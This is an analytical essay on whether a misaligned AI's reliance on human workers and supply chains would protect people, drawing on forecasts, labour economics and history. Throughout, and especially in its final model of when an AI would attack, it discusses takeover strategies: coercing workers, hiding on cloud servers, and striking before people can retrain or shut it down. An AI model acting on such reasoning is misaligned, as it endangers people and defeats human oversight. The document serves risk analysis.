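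Other forecasts are even faster. In *The industrial explosion*, written for the research group Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe three stages in which AI directs human workers, robots replace those workers, and nanotechnology then takes over from the robots. They think the amount of physical labour could eventually double in days. In an interview with Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expected superintelligent AI to create a robot economy within months by converting car factories. He also imagined the AI coaching unskilled workers through their phones.

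Kokotajlo points out that grass doubles in weeks and algae in hours, so physics must allow very fast growth. That is a fair point about the eventual limit, but it is little help in predicting growth in the first few years, when people would still have to build factories and make reducers.

Cotra's forecast looks too early. It requires general-purpose robots to work well by about 2030 and then spread rapidly through chipmaking, mining and power, which all still rely on people for repairs. Lee's estimate of a less than 10% chance within twenty years, however, looks too low. If a good prototype appeared by 2031, even his own range of 10 to 20 years from prototype to mass use would put mass use between 2041 and 2051, and a superintelligent AI might speed that up.

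### Would an AI have to practise in public?

Heninger expects people to get a warning, because they would notice an AI practising to run its own supply chain. In his post for AI Impacts, he adds that better robots wouldn't remove the need for practice, since most people have good hands and still find particular skills hard to learn.

But companies are already trying to give AI this practice. Microsoft has a team working on "self-maintaining datacenters", and its robots are meant to handle hardware from assembly to repair and decommissioning. According to TrendForce, SK hynix evaluates some of its staff partly on the successful use of AI software, because it can't meet the demand for memory by building fabs alone. Samsung has a further motive, since it has had a costly dispute with its union over bonuses and unmanned fabs would weaken the union.

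In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines a future in which automated factories mostly make components for other automated factories, and AI designs machines that people mostly don't understand. People have installed cameras and hired auditors to catch anything suspicious, but they aren't trying to prevent the automation.

Even people who recognised the danger might not stop it. Binder argues that if one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to a neighbouring one, and if the United States gave them up, China might not. Heninger's argument depends on people acting on what they see, but they would have strong financial and military reasons not to.

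Commercial automation still wouldn't test whether the whole supply chain could run for years without human help. A company might run a fab without people for a month, but it would keep engineers on call, and its suppliers would keep their staff. An AI would struggle to pass off a years-long test of the whole chain as ordinary business.

People might ask for such a test themselves. Heninger gives the example of asking an AI to show that it can recreate itself by designing von Neumann probes, which are hypothetical spacecraft that build copies of themselves. He calls this request obviously dangerous, but a government planning a factory on the Moon might not consider it dangerous.

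Heninger is probably right that a full rehearsal would be visible, but wrong to expect most of the practice to look suspicious. That visibility would therefore protect people mainly from an AI that insists on a full rehearsal, since an AI willing to take more risk could skip it.

### What to watch for

Neyer suggests watching for a sealed, fully automated data centre that repairs everything inside it and takes in only discarded electronics. He would consider one a huge warning sign, but in his experience the industry is far from building it.

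Such a building would show that robots can diagnose faults, salvage parts and make repairs without help, but not that AI was self-sufficient, because the discarded electronics would still come from human industry and the electricity might too. Its absence wouldn't be very reassuring either, because an AI could spread the same abilities across many ordinary data centres, recycling plants and factories, none of which would look like Neyer's building.

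Cotra would rather count the people AI systems depend on. She wants someone to map everything behind today's systems, including mines, chip factories and power plants, and work out each year how many humans could die without affecting the AIs. She guesses that tens of millions of people are still necessary, though she and Lee disagree about how far that number could fall.

This is the most direct measure of dependence, and it would include work done by specialised machines as well as humanoids. It would be hard to calculate because even chip companies don't know all their suppliers. It would also describe how the industry runs now, not what AI could do in an emergency. The count might still be in the millions when AI systems could already survive on salvage and slowly rebuild, as Byrnes imagines. Cotra herself expects a period in which a few people still do odd jobs and nobody is sure how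 replaceable they are.

Operators could also run a small version of the cut-off test by keeping human help out of one data centre or fab for a few months. If the site failed within days, that would be good evidence that it depends on people, but a site that kept running might still fail later.

If the number of humanoid robots rises quickly and they become cheap and easy to repair, Lee will take that as a sign that he was wrong. He would be impressed even if their hands were still poor, because people could redesign other machines to have bigger knobs. If robotics advances but few companies make humanoids, he will conclude that people are still doing an essential part of the work.

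Counting robots can overstate progress, since shipments rose several times over in 2026 while most of the robots did no productive work. More useful measures would be how many hours humanoids work without supervision, how often they break down, and whether other robots can fix them. Lee's test could also miss automation by other machines, so Cotra wants to see whether automation of any kind is taking over more of the supply chain. She also wants a graph of how robot hands improve, and says she would push back her forecast for robots if general-purpose robotics stagnated.

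These are all signs of AI replacing human workers with robots. Cotra thinks a superintelligence might instead develop tiny self-copying machines in a laboratory, and counts of robots or workers would give little warning of that.

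## How many people would a dependent AI need, and on what terms?

An AI that depended on human industry would need only the people who run that industry, and they wouldn't have to be free. Even Cotra's guess of tens of millions of people for today's AI systems is less than one per cent of humanity, and the number could fall much lower. In the past, being needed has made workers freer in some places and less free in others, depending largely on whether they could leave.

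### From tens of millions to thousands?

Lee doesn't dispute Cotra's guess about how many people AI systems would need today. They argue about how far that number could fall. Cotra asks whether AI systems might one day need only a thousand people doing unskilled manual work, wearing cameras and earpieces so the AI could direct them. These people wouldn't need the training of today's fab technicians, because the AI would have the knowledge.

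Lee thinks such a society could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, but with tens of millions of workers. If a thousand human bodies were enough, he says, the AI could use robots that broke down every week and keep repairing them. Cotra explains that she means a few thousand people alongside millions of robots. The robots would do nearly all the physical work, and people would do the rest, like a worker in an almost fully automated factory who moves things from one place to another.

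Lee still finds the number too low, because the leftover jobs are all over the world. Besides the mine in Chile, he mentions logging, climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables, and moving through crawl spaces to connect them. He doesn't know whether the total would be in the millions or the hundreds of millions.

The number of people the AI needs depends heavily on how many places need someone on site. Suppose, for illustration, that its industry has 20,000 sites and each needs 20 people to cover all the shifts. The AI then needs 400,000 people, even if each has only a few minutes of work a day. Automating more of the work won't lower that number until some sites need nobody at all. The AI could, however, manage with fewer people by sending one crew round several sites, or by closing a mine and using stockpiled material.

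Lee also seems to be thinking of a modern civilisation with all its products, and Cotra of whatever an AI population of reasonable size would use. An AI that only replaced its failed chips, or that ran the simpler industry Byrnes describes, would have fewer sites to staff. Lee's argument is convincing for a supply chain like today's but less so for a smaller one.

### Workers and everyone else

Even the larger estimates leave out most of humanity. Suppose the true number today is 30 million. Those workers need food, housing and doctors, so suppose that supporting each of them takes half of another person's working time. The people who provide that support need support too, which makes the total

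30 million × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 60 million workers

There are about 2.3 people in the world for every person with a job, so including the workers' children and other dependants brings the total to nearly 140 million, or under 2% of humanity. If the AI needed ten times as many workers, the total would be about 1.4 billion, or one person in six. Cotra's guess may already include some of the supporting workers, in which case these totals are too high.

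An AI would find it hard to act on a calculation like this, because it wouldn't know exactly which people it needed. Neyer's warning about drawing the line too narrowly would give it a reason to keep well over the minimum number of people, but that may still be far fewer than everyone.

Cotra wants to track how many people AI systems need because the number affects how an AI could take over. Once they need only thousands or hundreds, she says, a few coerced people or "willing defectors" become very important. A thousand people is about one in eight million of the world's population. An AI could probably find that many who would help for money, out of conviction, or without knowing whom they worked for. Donald Hobson, replying to Neyer, imagines an AI that poses as a human chief executive working remotely and sets up a small company to make robots. Its staff would think they had ordinary jobs.

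Force would also be easier at that scale, since a single large prison can hold several thousand people. To control tens of millions, an AI would need the help of governments or a large part of the economy.

### When did being needed make workers freer?

Ngo's warning to Neyer about enslaved workers applies to the present as well as the past. *Contagious coercion* (Raster, 2023) cites an International Labour Organization estimate that at least 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021. That is within the range of Cotra's guess, although many separate employers and governments, rather than a single ruler, hold these people.

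Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, model the employer's choice. A worker who turns down a job gets

ū − g

where ū is the value of the worker's best alternative and g is the harm the employer can threaten to do before the worker gets away. The worker will accept any terms at least that good. If the alternative is worth 10 and the threatened harm is 4, the employer has to offer only 6. Guards and fences cost money, so the employer weighs that cost against what it saves on pay.

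In this model, a shortage of workers can increase or reduce coercion. It raises the price of what they produce, so employers gain more by forcing people to work hard. But it can also improve the workers' alternatives (ū), because other employers compete for them. Coercion increases if the effect on price is larger than the effect on ū.

England after the Black Death is the best-known case of workers gaining from a labour shortage. The plague of 1348–49 killed perhaps 40–50% of the population. Parliament tried to cap wages and restrict movement with the Statute of Labourers of 1351, but landlords outbid one another for workers anyway. Peasants could leave for towns or other manors. By about 1500, serfdom, which had tied peasants to a lord's land and obliged them to work for him, had almost disappeared from England.

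In Estonia the same kind of shortage made serfdom harsher. The plague of 1710–12 and the accompanying war cut the population from about 400,000 to 170,000. Raster collected thousands of records of the work serfs owed on individual manors, then used the uneven spread of deaths in three plagues to estimate the effect of losing workers. Raster found that labour shortages substantially increased coercion, and that the increase was larger where serfs had fewer alternatives. The German-speaking landlords controlled access to the towns, returned runaways, and acted as judges in the local courts.

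Historians disagree about why the two halves of Europe diverged. As Naked Capitalism's *Labour Scarcity and Labour Coercion* (2018) recounts, Robert Brenner rejected the idea that labour shortages affected serfdom at all, and later scholars pointed to class struggle, state power and institutions, with explanations that differed by country. On any of these accounts, serfs did not become free just because their labour was needed.

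A misaligned AI that controlled most of the world could leave people with nowhere better to go. It might also gain more from coercion than a human employer would. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that more productive employers coerce more, because they want more effort and threats let them get it without paying for it. Good food and pay wouldn't prove that the workers were free, because coerced workers often receive nearly as much as comparable free workers, according to research that Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite.

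#### Would skill protect people?

Acemoglu and Wolitzky propose a reason why coercion is common in hard, low-skilled work and fairly rare in work that takes care or skills specific to one employer. In their model, workers who become more useful to a coercive employer get coerced more, so they have little reason to learn. This suggests that the engineers who maintain chipmaking machines are less likely to be coerced. They could also spoil wafers without a guard noticing, which is another reason not to coerce them.

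But skilled people can be forced to work too. The Soviet Union imprisoned many of its engineers and put them to work in prison design offices, where the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev and his team developed a successful bomber.

Cotra's cameras and earpieces would weaken this protection further, because workers would do only the physical work while the AI provided the skill. So companies that record what their engineers know and train AI on it could reduce workers' bargaining power long before they employed fewer people.

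### Would an AI have to control every country?

In a post for AI Impacts, Heninger responded to the threat of coercion by arguing that the skilled people are too scattered for an AI to control them all easily. Today's chip industry supports his argument, because some steps have only one supplier, whose staff could hold up everyone else.

But these people already cooperate without having been won over to a cause. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people could slowly lose influence to AI, gives the example of coffee, which farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas all help to supply, mostly out of self-interest. Similarly, someone who makes photoresist in Japan gets paid without knowing which AI will run on the finished chips. An AI could keep buying from such people through ordinary companies as long as it hid its aims.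 Heninger's reply is much stronger once people know what they are working for, but it becomes weaker the fewer people the AI needs.

Neyer expects a hostile AI to seek a single world government, and he doubts that it could enslave people without one. If several governments kept their own armies and even one left its people free, he argues, the AI's hardware everywhere else would be "constantly under attack". He thought a world government was forming at Davos, where the World Economic Forum meets, but the forum can't pass laws or command an army.

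Neyer has little historical support, because free and unfree labour have often existed side by side. Sweden had no serfdom at home, and its crown disliked the serfdom it found in Estonia, but landlords there resisted abolition even under Swedish rule. British mills bought cotton grown by American slaves for more than twenty years after Britain had abolished slavery in most of its empire. Governments might fight harder against an AI than against foreign slaveholders, since they could be its next target. They might also hesitate to attack it if it controlled a country with nuclear weapons.

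Rival governments would matter more as places to escape to. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's terms, a free country next door raises ū, the value of a worker's outside option, as towns did for English peasants. An AI would therefore have reason to close its borders or persuade other governments to send runaways back. Estonia's landlords did this by working together, so an AI might need only a few agreements between countries.

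### How could an AI rule people it still needed?

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests that AI systems could manipulate or coerce some people into building the industry the systems need, perhaps in secret. The AI does this in *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues. Cotra also thinks AI systems could rule the world while still relying on human workers, which can sound contradictory because the workers who run the power supply could shut it off.

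Estonia's landlords were in a similar position. In the late seventeenth century, Germans made up only 3–4% of the population, and the landowners among them lived off the work of Estonian peasants. Germans remained the dominant landowners for about 700 years, under a series of foreign rulers. The peasants rebelled several times without winning their freedom.

The landlords needed serfs as a group but could manage without any particular one. A single serf who refused to work could expect a beating, and serfs had to organise to refuse together. An AI could use the same advantage against the crews of its power stations. It could read their messages, punish the first few who stopped work, and cut off supplies to any town that joined them. If it couldn't survive a long stoppage, though, it might have to make concessions.

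Needing a workforce doesn't guarantee that its members will live long. Caribbean sugar planters relied completely on enslaved workers, but on most islands deaths exceeded births for generations, and the planters bought replacements. An AI with far more people than it needed could treat its workers with the same indifference.

Human rulers have also been vulnerable because they need guards. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states rely on people to staff their police and armies. Those people can refuse orders, overthrow the government or let others overthrow it, so a ruler can't do too much harm to the population that police and soldiers come from. Surveillance software and autonomous weapons could remove much of this check.

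Guarding people mostly requires processing information, while repairing a turbine requires physical work, so AI may automate much of the guarding before it automates the repairs. People would still be needed then, but they would have lost one of their main ways of limiting a ruler's power.

Uncertainty could also help the AI. Cotra expects a period when nobody knows how replaceable the last workers are. During that period, the workers might not dare to strike, because the AI might survive the strike.

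### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also become disempowered without any AI planning it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because these systems need people to function. They think this reliance on human work may give people more influence than the obvious means, voting and choosing what to buy, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

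For over a century, about 60% of American GDP has been paid to labour. People spend that income, which gives them a lot of influence over what the economy produces. States have also needed educated workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave them reasons to build schools and extend political rights. A government funded mainly by oil depends less on its citizens and can buy the loyalty of the elites and the army.

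Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar if AI does most of the work and governments tax its profits. Governments could share the money out, but citizens would then depend for their income on a state that no longer depended on them. Elections might continue while politicians increasingly relied on AI to write and interpret the laws.

The paper calls the milder outcome relative disempowerment. People might be richer than they are now and live in safer cities, but they would have less and less influence over the economy and the government. In absolute disempowerment, they would struggle to meet even their basic needs. Everyone could survive relative disempowerment, so an AI's dependence on people could prevent extinction without preventing this loss of influence.

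This account and the dependence argument both rest on the premise that being needed protects people. But the two kinds of protection could end at different times. An AI that relied on 5,000 people would have a reason to keep them alive, while everyone else would already have lost the bargaining power that comes from work.

The Estonian evidence suggests that Kulveit and colleagues are too optimistic about how well dependence alone protects people. Estonia's landlords depended on peasant labour far more than a modern government depends on any one group of workers, but gave the peasants few rights. Dependence seems to help people most when they can also organise, move away or vote.

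Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the paper is too pessimistic about resistance. He objects that all its feedback loops make the problem worse and that its society slides towards catastrophe with no meaningful opposition. He argues that people act on what they expect, as when enough customers believe a rumour about a sound bank and ruin it by withdrawing their money. The expectation of very advanced AI could therefore cause major social upheaval before the AI exists.

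Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and they think an automated security force could stop protests before they had much effect. These are reasons organised opposition might fail, but they don't show that it would fail everywhere. Jedlička doesn't show that it would succeed either, and he uses his historical comparisons mainly as illustrations.

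A strike works best while the strikers are hard to replace. Samsung's union, for example, would lose most of its leverage once the company's fabs could run without its members. The resistance Jedlička expects would therefore be most effective before automation has spread through the supply chain, when many people may not yet see a reason to resist.

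## Would people be worth keeping once machines could replace them?

Once machines could do every job, people's work would probably be worth less to an AI than the land used to feed them. The AI might still keep some people as insurance, or because it cared about them slightly, and in the long run that could take very little of its resources. But neither reason involves needing human industry, and an AI could act on either without keeping all eight billion people.

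### Replacing people one job at a time

Ngo objected to Neyer that an AI could gradually automate everyone away. Ngo argued that this would happen by default, because humans are cheap now but won't always be the cheapest option. It would also leave people with less power over the future, which would suit an AI whose goals conflict with theirs.

Gradual replacement avoids most of the danger that Neyer sees in a sudden attack. Suppose an AI's industry has 1,000 kinds of job and machines take over 50 of them each year. If a machine fails, the people who did the job last year can step in while the AI repairs the machine. After twenty years the AI no longer needs people, and its survival has never depended on a whole industry of untested machines.

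An AI that controlled people's food and housing could also shrink the human population without killing anyone, by discouraging births over a century or two. Horse numbers fell partly this way. The world has about 40% fewer horses than in 1890, and Europe about 90% fewer. Owners sent many to slaughter, but they also stopped breeding replacements for animals they no longer needed. The AI's dependence on people would not protect anyone at any stage of this decline, because each group would lose its protection when machines took over its work.

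Neyer doubts that replacing everyone would be worth the expense.

### Does a person cost less than a robot?

Neyer argues that human bodies repair and copy themselves with little or no outside help, run on about 90 watts and consist mostly of carbon and water, which are abundant. The same person can unplug a fibre-optic cable or debug a neural network. A robot needs scarcer materials, as well as electricity that the AI could put to better use.

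Hobson replied that people take years to train, while a welding robot can start work as soon as it receives its instructions. People also need protection from radiation and many useful chemicals, and they make trouble if treated badly.

We can test Neyer's claim by comparing the energy needed for an hour of work by a person and by a machine. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, an essay by Yudkowsky for MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, puts a human's power use at 100 watts, or about 2,100 kilocalories a day. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, counts a full-time year as about 2,000 hours. This comparison assumes 18 years of childhood and 45 of work. Homes use roughly 350 watts per person worldwide, based on International Energy Agency totals, though a plain dormitory in a warm place might need only 50.

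Tesla said in 2022 that its Optimus robot prototype drew about 500 watts when walking briskly. An H100 chip to control it adds 700 watts. The other inputs are guesses: the robot works 6,000 hours a year for five years and takes 10,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to build.

| For each hour worked | Person | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Food or electricity | 0.44 kWh | 1.2 kWh |
| Childhood food or manufacture | 0.18 kWh | 0.33 kWh |
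| Shelter | 0.3–2.1 kWh | Very little |
| Total | 0.9–2.8 kWh | About 1.5 kWh |

On energy alone, a person and the robot are roughly equal. A person uses much less power at any given moment, but needs food and shelter around the clock, and for 18 years before starting work. The table understates the energy people need because it leaves out retirement, the energy used to grow and transport food, and the time of parents and teachers.

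The least certain number is how much computing a robot needs. Bara cites estimates that skilled physical work takes between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵, so a robot might need between one chip and a thousand. A robot with a thousand chips would draw about 700 kilowatts, and a person would be hundreds of times cheaper. Neyer could therefore be right about early robots, but he is unlikely to be right forever, because the human brain does the same job on about 20 watts, which shows that physics allows a far more efficient controller.

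#### Potatoes and solar panels

People compare much worse once land is counted. Hobson pointed out that humans get their energy from plants, and that photosynthesis is about ten times less efficient than solar panels, even if people eat only potatoes.

Hobson's tenfold figure understates the gap between crops and solar panels. At the world-average yield of about 20 tonnes a hectare, from UN Food and Agriculture Organization data, a potato field produces about 0.2 watts of food energy per square metre, averaged over the year. A solar panel in a fairly sunny place averages about 40 watts per square metre. Allowing for the gaps between rows of panels, a solar farm produces around 50 times as much energy per square metre of land as the potato field. Tenfold is closer to the gap for a crop growing at its best.

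One worker therefore needs about 500 square metres of potatoes, or 700 including a share of the food eaten in childhood. A robot doing the same 2,000 hours of work a year needs about 35 square metres of solar farm, so the person takes up 20 times as much land. With today's diets, the person takes up over 200 times as much, because the world has about 6,000 square metres of farmland per person, most of it pasture. An AI could feed people more efficiently, for example on bacteria grown with solar electricity, but it would still lose energy at every step of turning that electricity into food.

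While land is plentiful, none of this matters much. People already exist and feed themselves, so an AI that hired them would avoid having to build robots. The land starts to matter once the AI's own industry has grown enough to use it.

#### Repair, copying and materials

People have the advantage of being able to heal and reproduce, but they reproduce slowly. If an AI needed twice as many human workers, it would have to wait about twenty years for them to grow up and then train each one. Robot factories might double their output in a year, and every new robot could start with the skills of the best existing one.

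The argument from materials is weaker. Iron and aluminium make up about 13% of the Earth's crust, so most of a robot's weight could come from common metals, although its magnets and chips are harder to supply. Even if carbon and water are the best materials for a worker, the worker needn't be human. An AI might breed or engineer a creature that ate less, learned faster and never refused to work.

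Hobson also questioned whether an AI would keep people just because they cost less than robots. He thought it could manage without people even if its robots took ten times as long to do a job, provided the robots were reliable. An AI with no deadline might prefer robots it could trust, even if human workers were cheaper.

### Would trade keep people alive?

Economists have a more general reason to think people would still have something to offer. Under the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo described in 1817, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

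Suppose that in an hour an AI can test 100 chips or clean ten filters, and a person can test one chip or clean one filter. The AI gives up ten chip tests for each filter it cleans, while the person gives up only one. If the AI gives the person goods worth five chip tests for each filter the person cleans, both are better off.

Now suppose the person must earn goods worth three chip tests per hour to pay for food and shelter. The AI then builds a simple robot that cleans a filter at a cost of two chip tests, so it won't pay a person more than two. Trade at that price would still benefit both sides, since the person could earn only one by testing chips, but the person would starve.

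#### What might happen to wages

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes the same point and guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance of this happening to human wages within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He uses a standard model in which total output is

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ

where A stands for technology, L for labour and K for capital such as factories and roads. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker:

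wage = a × A × Lᵃ⁻¹ × Kᵇ

AI workers that can fully replace people count as labour. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.3, and AI increases labour and capital a thousandfold, wages halve. They fall because a + b is less than 1, which reflects the fixed supply of things like land. Better technology raises A and could more than make up for this for many years, but Barnett expects progress to slow as it approaches physical limits. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) uses a similar model, in which wages also fall as machines that can fully replace workers accumulate.

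Restrepo (2025) is more optimistic about wages in *We Won't be Missed*. In his model, AI eventually does all the work that economic growth depends on, because any part left to humans would fall further and further behind and limit growth. People then earn at most what it would cost to run the computers that could replace them. Restrepo finds that average wages are higher than before AGI, but labour's share of total income falls towards zero.

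The two economists disagree mainly because Barnett's model includes land. Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo's condition for higher wages, that "compute and human skill are the only scarce resources". People also need farmland, so Barnett's model is the better guide to whether they could afford to eat.

Restrepo's figures also suggest that human work might eventually add very little. He cites estimates of up to 10¹⁸ operations a second for a human brain and 10⁵⁴ for the computers an economy might one day have. At those rates, eight billion brains would have less than one part in 10²⁶ of the computers' capacity.

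#### Two possible exceptions

Bara argues that physical work could stay valuable for much longer than office work, because automating it takes far more computing. In his example, machines take over the mental work after about 12 years and the physical work after about 92.

The 92-year figure is unreliable. Bara's introduction gives the world's AI computing as about 10²² operations a second, but the example uses 10²² a year. Correcting this cuts the wait to about six years. The example also has only half a million workers, and using the world's 3.5 billion as well brings the wait to about 50 years. Bara's more general result still holds, that physical work keeps a share of income permanently only if automating it is impossible or computing power stops growing.

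*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) replies to Restrepo that humans "will indeed be missed", because somebody has to decide what AI should do and check that it did. That may be true of an AI that works for people, but a misaligned AI has its own goals and wouldn't need humans to check that its work met human goals.

#### When taking pays better than trading

These models assume that people keep what they own. Barnett points out that even if wages fell below subsistence, people could live on dividends, welfare payments or charity. If a misaligned AI were in control, they could do so only as long as it respected their claims.

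In the filter example, hiring the person at a price between one and two chip tests saves the AI at most one test per hour. If the land that feeds the person could produce five tests' worth of electricity for every hour the person works, the AI gains more by taking the land, unless seizing it would use up more than the difference. In his essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky points out that Europeans could have traded peacefully with Native Americans, but Native Americans' labour wasn't necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land. Comparative advantage shows that trade is better than no trade, but not that it is better than theft.

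### Would people be useful as insurance?

In his prize essay, *You are Underestimating The Likelihood That Convergent Instrumental Subgoals Lead to Aligned AGI*, Neyer argues that an AI would have reason to keep people as a hedge, whatever their wages, because no AI can predict a chaotic world well enough to guarantee its own survival. A severe solar storm or a software flaw shared by every copy of the AI could destroy it and leave people alive.

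But this insurance works only if the survivors restart the AI. People who had lost control of the world to an AI would have good reason to leave it switched off, or to build one with different goals. The original AI would need to leave behind a saved copy and people loyal or ignorant enough to restart it.

People could also harm the AI while it was running. Let p be the chance that a disaster destroys the AI but spares people, q the chance that they then restore it, and r the chance that keeping them gets it permanently destroyed. Ignoring smaller effects and the cost of looking after them, people are worth keeping as insurance only if

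p × q > r

If p is 1% and q is 10%, r has to be below 0.1%. Nobody knows the actual values, but q could easily be the smallest.

#### How many people would it take?

Neyer doesn't say how many people an AI would need to keep, and the number depends on what they would have to do. A few dozen technicians might be enough to restart a stored copy on working machines. A group that had to last for centuries would need to be larger to avoid inbreeding and survive accidents. The anthropologist Cameron Smith estimated in 2014 that a starship on a multigenerational voyage should carry 14,000 to 44,000 people. Even 44,000 is less than one in 180,000 of the people alive today.

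Rebuilding the chip industry would take far more people. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems would need tens of millions, and they would have to keep practising to preserve their tacit knowledge. An AI that had automated its own industry would have to run a second, human one only as a precaution. This is the only version of the insurance argument that gives an AI a reason to keep a large population alive, and it would take by far the most resources.

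#### Other kinds of backup

An AI could instead store copies of itself deep underground or on the Moon, with their own power supplies and repair robots. It could build some of them with different chips and software, so that one flaw wouldn't disable them all. Unlike people, these backups could be designed to share its goals, so Neyer's distrust of copies is a weak reason to prefer humans.

People would be most useful against an unforeseen failure that affected every kind of machine. An AI that worried about this might reasonably keep a few thousand people as well as its other backups. Hobson's reply suggests that even this reason would fade once the AI had sent self-copying probes to other stars, because he thinks it would then be nearly certain to survive and a backup on Earth would add very little.

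### If sparing people is so cheap, why wouldn't an AI do it?

Even a very weak reason to keep people alive might be enough if doing so took almost no resources. Nate Soares and Paul Christiano argued about this in the comments on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*

Soares argues that an AI with no interest in people can take the Earth's resources as well as the rest of the solar system's. He says people haven't replaced cows partly because they can't yet turn a cow's parts into something more useful. A sufficiently capable AI could rearrange a human's atoms into a better trading partner, or into a drone that doesn't need to be paid.

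Christiano replied that Soares should estimate how much the AI would gain. He guesses that killing humans would give it only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion more resources. Sparing them would mainly slow the AI's expansion, because it would have to keep the Earth livable, and he thinks the delay would be closer to a month than a year. His estimate is plausible for an AI that wants to spread through the universe. Cosmic expansion carries roughly one part in several billion of the reachable galaxies out of reach each year, so a month's delay would lose about one part in tens of billions.

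Christiano argues that when keeping humans alive takes so small a share of resources, even a slight preference for or against human survival would matter more than the resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting nature or treating fictional characters well. He doubts that anyone can be confident an AI would not care at all about the civilisation that made it.

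He still puts the chance that an AI takeover kills billions of people at about 50%. He thinks rival AIs might grab resources from humans to win a war with each other, and a weak AI might kill people because it had no safer way to take control. Some AIs might also be impatient, dislike humans or want the Earth in particular.

Soares answered that he hadn't thought much about the details. He doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks one AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans, but he expects such an AI to replace humanity with an improved imitation, which he counts as killing us.

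The disagreement is therefore less about the resources needed to keep people alive than about what an AI would care about. Yudkowsky agrees that the amount is small. If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a hole just big enough to light the Earth would lose it 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault could easily afford but wouldn't necessarily hand over.

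Neyer's insurance is more attractive if sparing people takes few resources. If it took a billionth of an AI's resources, it would be worth doing as long as people raised the AI's chance of survival by more than one in a billion, after subtracting the danger they posed. But Christiano's figure is a share of everything an AI might eventually reach in space. Before the AI left the Earth, people would be using a much larger share of what it could reach, since farmland covers more than a third of the land outside Antarctica.

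Ryan Greenblatt uses similar reasoning to estimate rough odds in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He gives an AI in full control about an 85% chance of having at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because it cared about them or because someone else, such as aliens, would reward it. Allowing for impatience, competition and violence during the takeover, he estimates that it would kill about half of all people on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. These estimates depend heavily on the 85% figure. One reader put the chance of such a motive at no more than 10–15%, which would make extinction the likely outcome.

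People who were kept alive might not keep much else. Greenblatt points out that an AI with only a slight preference for keeping people alive could put them in a shelter while its industry boiled the oceans. It might also scan their brains and run them as software, which he thinks could take as little as a trillionth of its resources.

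## When might an AI attack people it still needs?

An AI that depended on people might still attack them if it expected them to stop it before it could replace them. Killing everyone would be a bad gamble, but it could still be better for the AI than certain defeat. The choice depends on how much danger people pose to the AI, how long it would have to wait before it could replace them, and what it wants. Tests and incidents so far suggest that AI systems break rules mainly to succeed at a task, with much less evidence that they do so to survive.

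### Why waiting is dangerous for the AI

While a misaligned AI waits for robots to take over human jobs, people might switch it off, retrain it to have different goals, or replace it with a newer model for ordinary commercial reasons. Someone might also build a rival AI.

As one commenter on LessWrong pointed out, an AI could attack before it has its own chip factories if it is confident that it can make chips later. The commenter thought even refuelling power stations could wait a while, because demand for electricity would collapse once everyone outside the data centres stopped using it. That is optimistic, since most grids would probably fail within days, but the point about chips is reasonable because existing ones could last for years. On this view, the AI weighs the danger from people and rivals against the danger of not building its own industry in time.

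The person who had started that discussion thought an AI could avoid the choice by hiding. It could earn money online, pay its server bills and run unnoticed on cloud servers, and it would have every reason to want human society to continue. The commenter replied that hiding from people wouldn't protect it from another misaligned AI, which would probably seize every computer and shut down its competitors. The reply assumes a very powerful rival, but no AI could rule one out while companies kept building better systems.

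A reader of an essay that disputed Yudkowsky's views argued that an AI will prefer to attack early, because it will probably fail to reach its goals if it destroys the human supply chain but will certainly fail if it lets people retrain it. If that is right, people can't count on the years when an AI still depends on them as a safe period for solving alignment.

Someone answered that an AI unable to maintain its own machines could not rebuild a supply chain either, so its chances might be very poor. It might do better to change its goals to something people would accept, and so keep part of its original goals. The same person warned against relying on an AI's dependence as a substitute for alignment.

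### A simple model of the choice

These arguments are easier to compare with numbers. The following model is only an illustration. Suppose an AI can either attack now or wait until it is self-sufficient and attack then. Let

- p be the chance that it would defeat people if it attacked now
- s be the chance that it would then survive without them
- h be the chance, each year, that people or a rival stop it while it waits
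- T be the number of years until it is self-sufficient
- q be the chance that it would succeed if it attacked then.

If success is worth 1 to the AI and every other outcome is worth 0, it does better to attack now when

p × s > (1 − h)^T × q

If p is 80%, s is 10%, T is ten years and q is 90%, attacking now gives the AI an 8% chance of success. If h, the chance that people stop it in any given year, is 5%, waiting gives it a 54% chance, so it waits. If h is 30%, waiting gives it only a 2.5% chance, so it attacks. The two options are equally good when h is about 21%.

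None of these values is a measurement, and p is far too high for the AI systems of 2026. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do and resisting attempts to shut them down.

The table gives the yearly danger above which attacking now becomes the better choice, with p and q unchanged.

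| Chance of surviving without people | 5 years to wait | 10 years | 20 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 38% | 21% | 9% |
| 10% | 38% | 21% | 11% | 5% |
| 50% | 15% | 8% | 4% | 2% |

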